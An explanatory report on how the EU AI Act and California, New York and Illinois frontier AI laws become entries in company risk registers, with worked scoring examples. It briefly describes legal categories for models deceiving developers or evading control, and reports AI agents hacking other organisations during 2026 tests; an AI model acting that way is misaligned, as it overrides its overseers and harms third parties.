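# New AI regulation in company risk registers: compliance risk and safety risk

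## What a risk register records, and for whom

A risk register is a company's working list of things that could go wrong. Each entry describes one risk, scores it, names the person responsible for it and sets out what the company plans to do. Senior managers use the list to decide which risks get money and staff. Banks, airlines and government departments keep registers. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, almost certainly do too.

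Those developers now have a new kind of item to enter. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require them, in different ways, to prepare for the possibility that a model causes harm on a very large scale, with penalties if they don't. A company can enter such a law in its register because it creates a risk of fines and lawsuits, and because it reflects legislators' judgement that the models could hurt people outside the company. The legal risk is real, but a company that records only that risk may have missed the reason for the law.

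### One entry, field by field

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical guidance, publishes a sample risk register for an invented organisation in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025). Enterprise risk management means handling all of an organisation's risks together instead of department by department. The register's top-priority row concerns ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

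The row begins with a description that gives a cause (a malicious outsider), an event (a ransomware attack) and a consequence (the financial systems become unavailable). A good description also mentions the weakness that lets the event happen, such as the missing conduit in another of NIST's examples, where builders cut a fibre-optic cable. The word "ransomware" alone would be too vague for anyone to estimate the risk.

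The specimen gives likelihood and impact scores of 0.9 each, on scales that run to 1, and multiplies them to get an exposure of about 80 per cent, which counts as high. The theft of a computer from the reception desk is nearly as likely, at 0.75, but its impact is only 0.1, so its exposure is 7.5 per cent and the organisation accepts the risk. Many companies use words such as "high" and "low" instead of numbers. Either way, someone has to choose the values, which is hard for ransomware and harder for a law with no record of enforcement.

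Both estimates should take account of existing safeguards, or "controls", such as backups. Risk managers call the risk without any controls "inherent risk" and the risk that remains after the company has responded "residual risk". Each entry has an owner, a named person accountable for it, who has to take further action if the residual risk exceeds what the leadership has agreed to tolerate.

A company can respond to a risk in four standard ways: accept it, transfer part of the loss to someone else (usually an insurer), mitigate it by adding safeguards, or avoid it by giving up the activity. NIST's organisation mitigates the risk by spending $3.7 million on dividing up its networks and improving its backups.

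The last field, often kept in a longer file rather than in the row itself, is the key risk indicator, a measurement the owner watches because a change in it suggests that the risk is growing. Useful indicators give warning before the harm occurs. For example, a rise in outsiders scanning the company's network may come before an attack, whereas an audit of login records reveals a break-in only afterwards.

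*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes a register for AI developers with much the same columns: an owner, the level of risk before and after mitigation, key risk indicators, the status of the mitigations and an action plan. A key risk indicator might be a model's score on a test of whether it can help someone build a weapon.

### Who looks after the entries

Large companies commonly divide this work among three groups, an arrangement known as the three lines model. The first line is the teams that make the product, who own the risks their work creates. The second line includes functions such as risk management and compliance, which advise the first line and are also meant to challenge it. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management, checks the work of the other two and reports to the board. Schuett (2023), in *Three lines of defense against risks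 from AI*, cites a survey of internal auditors in 166 countries in which 75 per cent of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk, and its critics complain that the second line is often too close to the people pursuing profit, or sees only what the first line chooses to show it.

According to Schuett, research leads and product managers would form the first line in an AI company, answering to a chief scientist or chief technology officer, and the risk and legal teams would form the second. Most big technology companies already had a risk team in 2023, but Schuett describes these teams as mostly concerned with business risks such as litigation and reputation. The technical safety, ethics and policy teams rarely saw risk management as their responsibility. If that was right, the people who kept the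 register often weren't the ones who studied dangerous models, and the register probably gave more weight to lawsuits. The claim about the register's contents is an inference, since Schuett had no registers to examine.

Schuett also found no public sign that AI companies had adopted the three lines model. Later evidence is patchy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies, which are the companies' own policies for testing models for dangerous capabilities and deciding what safeguards those models need. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and only Microsoft explicitly designated risk owners. Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer who approved training and deployment decisions, but the reviewers could not tell whether that post belonged to the first line or the second. They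 scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

### Compliance risk and safety risk

Compliance risk is the chance that a company breaks a law and suffers for it, through fines, lawsuits, lost market access or a damaged reputation. Safety risk is the chance that the company's models seriously harm people, whether or not anyone breaks a law.

The two terms reflect different definitions of risk, each from an international standard. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts them. ISO 31000, the general standard, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. This covers compliance risk, since obeying the law can be one of those objectives. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety standard, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, which excludes the possibility of a fine.

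A case from 2025 shows the difference between compliance risk and safety risk. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's test results, although its framework committed it to sharing such results. A draft of the framework also set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the final version, published in August 2025, omitted them. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4's results on tests of hacking ability exceeded the draft's thresholds.

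SB 53, which fines developers that violate their own frameworks, was not yet in force. If it had been, the missing model card would have created a compliance risk even if Grok 4 were incapable of hurting anyone. Deleting the thresholds would have lowered the compliance risk, because it removed a promise that xAI could break, but it would not have changed the model's ability to help a hacker.

### Harm to the company and harm to everyone else

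Quinn and colleagues state that the main purpose of enterprise risk management, in both public bodies and private firms, is to protect the organisation's mission, finances and reputation. Their ten-row sample register for a whole enterprise has a separate impact column for each of these three.

| Field | Flaw in product quality | Regulatory compliance failure |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | Reputational damage and reduced sales | Fines, penalties and legal fees |
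| Financial impact | Moderate | Moderate for running costs, low for capital |
| Reputation impact | High | High |
| Mission impact | High | Low |
| Likelihood | Low | Moderate |
| Exposure | Low | Moderate |
| Priority among ten risks | Tenth | Fourth |
| Owner | Product development | Legal department |

Neither row has a place for the injury to a customer hurt by the faulty product, only for the sales and goodwill the company loses as a result. The specimen is a teaching aid from a cybersecurity guide, and a real company can add any column. NIST lists safety among the risks an enterprise may face, and a developer whose stated mission is to make AI safe could also enter a disaster under "mission". But a company that used the template unchanged would have to restate harm to the public as harm to itself before it could score that harm.

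Recording harm to the public as a risk to the company leaves something out for most products, and may leave out nearly everything for frontier AI. Malcolm Murray, one of the reviewers of the twelve frameworks, argues in AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) that most risk management techniques evolved to protect a specific entity, such as a person or a company. Some of the most important AI risks are externalities, harms that fall on people outside the transaction. If a terrorist uses a model to develop a biological weapon, society bears most of the harm, not the developer. Murray wants AI companies to keep enterprise risk management, and recommends its use of internal and external auditors. For harm to society, he points them to environmental risk assessment, which weighs damage to health, ecosystems and the economy side by side.

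Harm to outsiders can also hurt the company, because victims sue, customers leave and regulators intervene. Schuett grants that the company's interests and those of outsiders sometimes coincide, since preventing accidents is one way to prevent litigation, and Quinn and colleagues tell risk managers to count such secondary losses. A careful register would therefore reflect a catastrophe at least partly, through the losses it would cause the company.

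Harm to the public may barely show in a company's risk register, though, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. If an accident cost the public $50 billion and the developer $2 billion in settlements and lost sales, a register that scores harm to the company would put it at $2 billion. The standard responses to risk also address the company's loss. Insurance reduces what the developer loses but does nothing for the people hurt, which is why Ziosi and colleagues, writing from a safety perspective, leave risk transfer and acceptance out of what they call mitigation.

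The limits of tolerable risk also differ. One established technique, risk-bearing capacity, sets the limit at what an organisation can absorb without endangering its own stability. Safety regulators base the limit on harm to the people at risk. Ziosi and colleagues report that in the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, regardless of the operator's wealth. Governments also keep registers on behalf of whole populations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, cites Britain's National Risk Register, which has a category for catastrophic events.

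### What outsiders can see

Companies, including frontier developers, almost never publish their risk registers. A candid list of weaknesses would help competitors and attackers, and it could help a plaintiff's lawyer. Only a few details are public. NVIDIA's safety framework describes a "comprehensive repository of potential hazards" that the company maps to its assets, which sounds very much like a register. But Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies publishes probability or severity scores for its risks, so the public can't see how a company ranks them even when it is known to keep a list.

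European rules come closest to requiring a register. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, one of the Code's measures has signatories follow a set process to list systemic risks. The Act uses this term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. Because the list concerns harm to the public, a signatory would have to record its own exposure to fines elsewhere, presumably in a register that the legal department helps to fill in.

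Outside graders also have limited evidence of what companies record about risk. The Future of Life Institute sent companies a questionnaire on topics including whistleblowing, external testing and safety teams for its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). OpenAI came first in the risk assessment category, partly because it runs a broader set of evaluations. That result is evidence about OpenAI's testing, but it doesn't show what its managers write down once the results come in, or who reads it.

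Three kinds of public document have to stand in for the registers, and each has its own slant. Securities filings contain risk factors, the warnings that US law requires companies to give investors, so they dwell on harm to the company. Safety frameworks are about harm to outsiders and have little reason to mention fines. Someone who read only the filings would conclude that AI companies worry about lawsuits, and someone who read only the frameworks would conclude that they worry about pathogens. Both conclusions would owe a good deal to the choice of document. (Some companies now publish a separate compliance framework as well, to show how they meet the new laws.)

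As Stelling and colleagues point out, a company may do more or less in private than it promises in its published framework, and nobody outside can tell which without independent audits. Incident reports, the third kind, are a partial check because they describe what a model did and how the company reacted, but they seldom show whether anyone had entered the danger in a register beforehand.

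## What the frontier AI laws require and what breaking them costs

Four of the laws behind the new register entries place safety duties specifically on frontier developers. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed a first version in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. That amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original article with a new one. In July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, making Illinois the third state with such a law, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety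 Law* (2026) by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues.

The three state laws share most of their wording. The European law is broader, and much of its practical detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of its Code of Practice.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates | Developers training with more than 10²⁶ operations; fullest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | As California | As California |
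| Harm | Systemic risk: large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | Catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | As California | As California |
| Framework | Under the Code, sent to the AI Office | Published and reviewed yearly | As California | As California, plus a yearly independent audit |
| Other reports | Under the Code, a report on each model to the AI Office | Public report with each new model; summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | As California | As California |
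| Incident deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | As New York |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As New York |
| Enforcer | European Commission, through its AI Office | Attorney General | Attorney General, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General, with the state emergency management agency |
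| Start | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |

The "operations" in the top row are the arithmetic steps a computer performs to train a model, and their number is a rough proxy for the model's capability. The EU's threshold is a tenth of the states', so it covers more models. Reaching it creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold.

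### The harm each law describes

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and by how the harm comes about. The developer's work must create a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
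- carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

New York and Illinois copied this definition almost word for word. The single-incident rule excludes harm that builds up gradually. If a model helped 1,000 unconnected fraudsters steal $2 million each, the $2 billion in losses would probably not count, because no single theft would come near the threshold. The states also exclude harm from information that people could get in much the same form without an AI model.

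The laws address safety risk, though they don't call it that. None of the three states counts a fall in the value of shares as property damage, so a collapse in the developer's own share price is not a harm under these laws, even though it would rank near the top of a register that scores harm to the company.

The California Legislature also said it was concerned that advanced systems could pose catastrophic risks unless companies develop them with "careful diligence and reasonable precaution". It expected the danger to come from malfunctions as well as malicious use, and gave hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. It added that models from smaller companies might one day pose the same risks. New York's findings repeat the concern without the examples. A risk manager can take a threshold for impact from these laws, but neither legislature estimated how likely a catastrophe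 is.

The AI Act defines systemic risk without a casualty figure, as a risk that is specific to the most capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through the products built on those models. The impact can come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code of Practice lists four risks that every signatory must assess. Three of them (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and offensive hacking) match concerns in the American state laws. The fourth, which has no counterpart in those laws, is harmful manipulation, or using a model to distort people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale.

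### Which incidents a developer has to report

The states' duty to report incidents is narrower than their definition of catastrophic risk might suggest. SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, tampers with or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it behaves), and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
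- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A single injury makes an incident reportable if the developer has lost control of the model, but property damage alone has to exceed $1 billion. On a plain reading, a developer whose model broke into another company's computers might have nothing to report if nobody was hurt, the damage was modest and the model had not deceived the developer. New York and Illinois use the same four categories of incident.

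The Code of Practice requires signatories to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach (expressly including cyberattacks) within five days, a death within ten days, and other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within fifteen days.

California's 15-day limit runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. New York and Illinois allow three days, starting when the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A developer in those states can't extend the deadline by delaying its own decision about whether one occurred.

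### Publishing a policy, following it and limiting the risk

A law can require a company to publish a safety policy, to follow that policy, or to keep risk at an acceptable level. A company could meet the first two requirements by publishing and following a weak policy while its models remained dangerous.

All three state laws require large developers to publish a policy and to follow it. None of them sets a limit on the risk.

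SB 53 requires a company to publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessors, the security of model weights, and risks from the company's internal use of its own models. The law leaves the substance of each approach to the company. For example, a framework has to describe how the company approaches using third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but the law sets no minimum amount of outside testing. The New York State Senate went slightly further by requiring a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject.

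Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments and the results whenever they release a new frontier model. They may redact trade secrets and security details if they explain the redactions. The states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

The duty to follow the framework makes once-voluntary promises legally binding. But the company writes those promises, including the thresholds at which they apply, so it can lower its compliance risk by promising less. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to prefer vague commitments, although outsiders can't tell how often legal departments act on it.

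SB 53 puts some limits on how a company can weaken its safety framework. A company that removed every threshold, much as xAI did with its draft in 2025, might now breach the duty to publish a compliant document, since thresholds are one of the ten subjects a framework must cover. A company can still lawfully raise its thresholds or make them vaguer, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

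Enforcing SB 53 also requires finding out whether a company is keeping its promises. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California would have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. This slightly understates the state's access to information, because developers must also send it summaries of their assessments of internal use. But the companies write those summaries themselves, and SB 53 requires no independent audit.

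Illinois will require an audit every year from 2028. The auditor cannot have a financial stake in the developer, gets access to unredacted documents, and must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's framework and disclosure rules. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes this as a shift from documenting risk management to demonstrating that it works as intended.

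Cooley's description is fair for internal controls, which the auditor has to assess in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. But the Illinois General Assembly did not ask auditors to judge whether a company's thresholds are low enough to protect people, so a developer with lax thresholds could pass the audit.

California and Illinois also rely on whistleblowers as a check on companies. Both states protect employees who report a serious danger to the public even if the company has broken no rule, so the protection covers safety risk as well as compliance risk. Both also require an anonymous internal channel, monthly updates to the employee and quarterly reports to directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) incorrectly describes these requirements as going further than California's SB 53. New York's law has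 no whistleblower provisions.

Only the EU requires developers to act on the risk itself. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A developer that did nothing about a known danger would break this law even if it had published an excellent policy.

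The Act doesn't specify how much risk may remain after mitigation. Under the Code, each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, includes a safety margin, and goes ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. The company has to justify that judgement to the AI Office, which can dispute it. Developers have less freedom than under the state laws, but far more than British nuclear operators, who face a fixed limit on the risk of death.

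The Code is also voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show by other means that it does.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have limited the risk directly by prohibiting large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendment dropped that prohibition and adopted California's approach.

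### What a violation costs

The state laws penalise a large developer for failing to publish or submit a required document, making a forbidden statement, or failing to report an incident or comply with its own framework. Illinois also penalises failing to commission the audit. No penalty clause covers the catastrophe itself. A company whose model contributed to 60 deaths would owe nothing under SB 53 if it had followed its framework, published honest documents and reported on time.

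The fines are small for companies of this size. California's maximum fine for one violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for the "large" category, and 0.005 per cent for a developer with $20 billion. The EU could fine the larger developer up to $600 million.

Fines for several violations could add up, but SB 53 doesn't explain how to count violations. A company that skipped a promised test on five models might have committed one violation or five. The main penalty clauses in the state laws mention only large frontier developers. Smaller ones also have to report incidents and publish basic information about their models, but they face no fine under those clauses.

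New York and Illinois also bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers only the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees.

Losing access to a market could cost more than any of these fines. The AI Act lets the Commission restrict a model's availability in the EU or order its withdrawal or recall. The American laws give regulators no comparable power over a dangerous model.

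All three states specify that developers' new duties add to their existing ones and don't limit existing remedies. New York and Illinois rule out private lawsuits based on the new acts, but someone injured by a model could still try to sue under ordinary liability law. A register entry that listed only the $1 million fine would therefore understate the legal exposure, perhaps greatly.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

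The Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. By October the AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information to providers of the most advanced models. The requests dealt with security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, according to Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, quoted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

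OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly received requests because their AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had hacked into other organisations during tests that summer. Both companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations in December 2026 or January 2027. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, it had announced no formal proceedings or fines against either company.

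Those cases could depend on whether the AI Act covers testing. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption excludes both incidents. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is harder to make under California's law, because its definition of catastrophic risk covers the development, storage and use of a model as well as its deployment.

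California has gone further than the EU, though it is unclear whether it did so under SB 53. Its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into OpenAI's agents after they attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a subpoena at the end of September and said the state was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws.

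California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites in its heading the state's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, both older and broader than SB 53. Some of the allegations, that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to comply with its own internal policies, resemble conduct that SB 53 penalises. No court has ruled on them. As of early December 2026, California doesn't appear to have collected any penalty under SB 53.

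California is seeking court orders as well as money, and the orders could require OpenAI to change how it tests models. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and of withholding details of the full range of incidents it knew about. The accusation lends some support to the worry that regulators depend on what companies choose to disclose.

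The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces a general federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, also has open inquiries. None of the four frontier AI laws gives it a role, so its inquiries add to a developer's legal exposure without testing those laws. New York and Illinois have taken no enforcement action under their acts because the duties have not begun.

Incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law. The state's Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymized annual summaries beginning on 1 January 2027. Until the first summary appears, outsiders have little way of knowing how many incidents developers have reported.

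## How a new law becomes a register entry and gets a score

Companies in heavily regulated industries handle new laws through a routine called regulatory change management. Someone notices the law, works out whether it applies, compares its requirements with what the company already does, and makes sure somebody fixes the differences. Banks' routines are especially formal because supervisors inspect them. *Managing Change Effectively* (Burns, 2016), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, sets out the steps. The Reserve Bank's examiners had found violations at banks that handled such changes badly. Frontier developers say little about their routines, but their lawyers and risk managers probably follow much the same steps.

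This example uses an invented developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, and all figures given for it are illustrative. In its safety framework, the company promises strict controls on who can copy its models' weights, but its engineers haven't finished building them. It is therefore violating SB 53, which requires it to follow its own framework, and probably also the AI Act's requirement of adequate cybersecurity. A thief who copied the weights could remove the model's safeguards and use it to attack power grids or hospitals.

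### From the bill to the gap

The company first has to notice the bill. COSO's *Compliance Risk Management* (2020), guidance from a private body sponsored by five American accounting and finance associations, warns that interviews with employees turn up the laws they already work with but may miss new ones. It also suggests watching regulators' alerts and using tracking software. Information about the hazard is most complete at this stage, before anyone has summarised the bill. A lawyer who reads all of SB 53 will come across the dangers that prompted it, but a manager who sees only an alert with a title, a status and a start date probably won't.

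According to COSO, most organisations' top-level risk registers include an entry for regulatory change. If senior managers first encounter a frontier AI bill under that entry, they see it alongside changes to tax and employment law, as another source of cost.

Next, the company decides whether the law applies. For SB 53, it has to check its revenue and how much computation was used to train its models. Only the computation is related to how dangerous the models are, and only weakly.

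Someone then turns the law into a list of duties and deadlines. A legislature's findings about danger impose no duty, so the list can easily omit them. The definition of catastrophic risk stays on the list, but only as a test for which incidents the company must report.

In Burns's example from lending, an amended rule required lenders to give borrowers a copy of the appraisal, and a bank that emailed it also had to comply with a separate law on electronic signatures. A bank with a good process would identify both requirements, update its procedures and train its lending staff, but it could do so without anyone asking what happens to a borrower who never sees the appraisal.

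When the company looks for gaps, its lawyers have to ask the security engineers whether the promised controls exist. The engineers know what hazard the controls address, so they can bring that knowledge back into the process. But if the lawyers ask only whether the controls are in place, they will get a yes or a no, without an explanation of the hazard.

### Two events with one cause

The company can now write its entry. The cause is the unfinished controls, which could lead to two events. A regulator could find the breach and fine the company, or a thief could copy the model and people could be harmed.

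Guidance on compliance risk suggests scoring a new law by the fine. *Compliance Management Systems* (2018), a handbook for examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, defines compliance risk as a risk to the bank's own financial condition and resilience. COSO's definition also concerns penalties and other bad effects on the organisation or its staff.

The OCC expects a bank's compliance system to prevent harm to consumers, and COSO observes that most violations can hurt customers, employees or the public. Still, a lawyer who follows either body's definition of compliance risk will write an entry about the fine. The theft will get its own entry only if someone else, most likely in security or safety, writes it.

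### Scoring the missing safeguard

Suppose regulators have a 5 per cent chance each year of finding the breach. The top penalty is $1 million under SB 53 and $1.5 billion, or 3 per cent of turnover, under the AI Act. At those maximums, the expected fines are $50,000 and $75 million a year. Suppose the gap also creates a 0.1 per cent chance each year of a theft that leads to $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is then $100 million a year, most of it to people outside the company.

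Many companies would score these risks on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. This company uses five bands for each. Likelihood band 1 covers yearly chances under 1 per cent, and band 2 covers 1 to 10 per cent. Impact band 1 covers losses up to $1 million. The upper limit rises tenfold with each band up to band 4, and band 5 covers losses above $1 billion. The company multiplies the two band numbers to get the score.

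| Entry | Yearly chance | Loss | Expected yearly cost | Likelihood band | Impact band | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine under SB 53 | 5% | $1 million | $50,000 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Fine under the AI Act | 5% | $1.5 billion | $75 million | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Catastrophe after a theft | 0.1% | $100 billion | $100 million | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The European fine scores twice as high as the catastrophe, although its expected cost is a quarter lower.

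Both fines concern the same unfinished controls, which the same thief could exploit, but the California fine scores 2 and the EU fine scores 10. The scores differ only because legislators in California and the EU chose different penalties. A manager who took the entries in order of score would hurry to finish the controls because of the EU fine, and might leave them unfinished if the company did no business in Europe or the EU repealed the rule.

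The top impact band also covers both $1.5 billion and $100 billion, and the catastrophe would still score 5 if the harm were $10 trillion. The lowest likelihood band is just as coarse. If the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent, the expected harm would be $900 million, 12 times the expected European fine, but the score would still be 5. At 1 per cent, the catastrophe would score the same as the fine. It would score higher only above 10 per cent, when the expected harm passed $10 billion a year.

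### Why risk matrices go wrong

Other risk matrices have these faults too. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) examined the mathematics of such grids and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes under 10 per cent. Cox calls it "range compression" when very different risks get the same rating, as happened in the top impact band.

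Matrices can also rate a smaller risk above a larger one. They do worst when frequent events are mild and severe events are rare, and Cox shows that their rankings can then be worse than random. Many industrial accidents fit this pattern, as do the EU fine and the catastrophe, which the matrix ranked in the wrong order by expected cost.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems, including arithmetic on band numbers. The numbers rank the bands but don't measure the distances between them. In the example, the upper limit of impact band 4 is 100 times that of band 2, though its number is only twice as large. Adding the band numbers would suit a scale that rises in tenfold steps better than multiplying them, but the EU fine would still have the higher score, 7 to 6.

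A company's choice of scale can affect scores as much as its estimates do. COSO's sample scale puts anything rarer than once in ten years in its lowest likelihood band, which would include both the European fine (once in 20 years) and the catastrophe (once in 1,000 years). Both losses also exceed $100 million, where COSO's top impact band begins, so the two risks would get the same score.

*Risk Assessment in Practice*, an earlier COSO paper (Curtis and Carey, 2012), offers a sample scale that rates once in 20 years as "likely", the fourth of five bands. If the company used that scale and multiplied likelihood by impact, the fine would score 20 and the catastrophe 5. Both publications tell companies to adapt the samples to their own circumstances, but a risk manager could adopt either scale in good faith.

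One defence of the matrix is that nobody could know the chance of catastrophe was 0.1 per cent. If it were below 0.075 per cent, the EU fine would have the higher expected cost and the matrix's ranking would be correct. Ziosi and colleagues note that some frontier risks, such as loss of control, have no relevant historical data, and that numerical scores can create a false sense of precision.

An estimate that reflects the uncertainty might range from 0.01 to 1 per cent, which puts the expected harm between $10 million and $1 billion a year. The matrix doesn't show that uncertainty either, because it gives a 5 for almost the entire range. Safety registers could have the same problem. Ziosi and colleagues report that the EU's Code of Practice lets developers express systemic risks as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution.

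The score determines how much attention a risk gets next. Curtis and Carey describe a common process in which companies screen the whole list using rough bands, then analyze only the most important risks numerically. A catastrophe with a score of 5 might never get to the numerical analysis, where someone would calculate the $100 million.

COSO's sample matrix uses colours for the same purpose. Green risks get periodic reassessment and no specific response. For yellow risks, the owner must plan a response that needs no significant extra resources. Only red risks get a committee and a detailed plan. COSO also expects perhaps two or three of a compliance department's ten biggest risks to be among the whole organisation's top ten. The SB 53 fine, with a score of 2, would almost certainly appear only on the department's list.

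### Owner, response and indicator

The entry still needs an owner. In NIST's sample register, the legal department owned the regulatory failure. If this company does the same, a lawyer will own the risk of a fine. The lawyer can't build security controls but can make the promise in the framework vaguer, which would reduce the company's exposure under SB 53 without making the weights harder to steal.

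Finishing the controls would make both a fine and a theft less likely. COSO advises companies to weigh a control's benefits against its cost and any slowdown in the work. If the only recorded benefit is avoiding an expected SB 53 fine of $50,000 a year, the security team will struggle to justify even one engineer's salary. Recording the lower risk of theft as well would give the team a far stronger case.

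The indicator also depends on the event. For a compliance programme, COSO's examples include the share of staff who have completed their training and how quickly the company responds to issues. For a theft of model weights, the owner might track how many people can copy the weights or look for unexplained transfers of data out of the network. The owner could not tell from training completion rates whether more people had gained access.

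Burns recommends a final check some months after the change to confirm that it worked. This company's auditors could try to copy the weights themselves, which would give managers some information about both risks. If the auditors only confirmed that the new policy exists and that staff have signed it, managers would learn very little about the risk of theft.

### Counting more than the fine

A risk manager could fairly object that a competent company would consider more than the fine. COSO lists six kinds of impact to consider: legal penalties, the cost of investigating and repairing the problem, disruption to operations, damage to reputation, harm to health and safety, and lost ability to pursue strategic goals. It gives the example of a fire code breach, where the fine may be small but a fire could kill people.

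Adding the other legal and commercial losses changes the example considerably. Suppose the company earns a fifth of its revenue in Europe, and the Commission withdraws the company's models there for a year after one in ten findings of a breach. That adds a 0.5 per cent chance each year of losing $10 billion in sales, or an average loss of $50 million a year. Suppose also that a finding in California costs $200 million in legal fees, settlements and lost customers.

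| Entry | Expected yearly cost, fine only | Expected yearly cost, wider losses | Score, fine only | Score, wider losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of SB 53 | $50,000 | About $10 million | 2 | 8 |
| Breach of the AI Act | $75 million | $125 million | 10 | 10 |
| Catastrophe after a theft | $100 million | $100 million | 5 | 5 |

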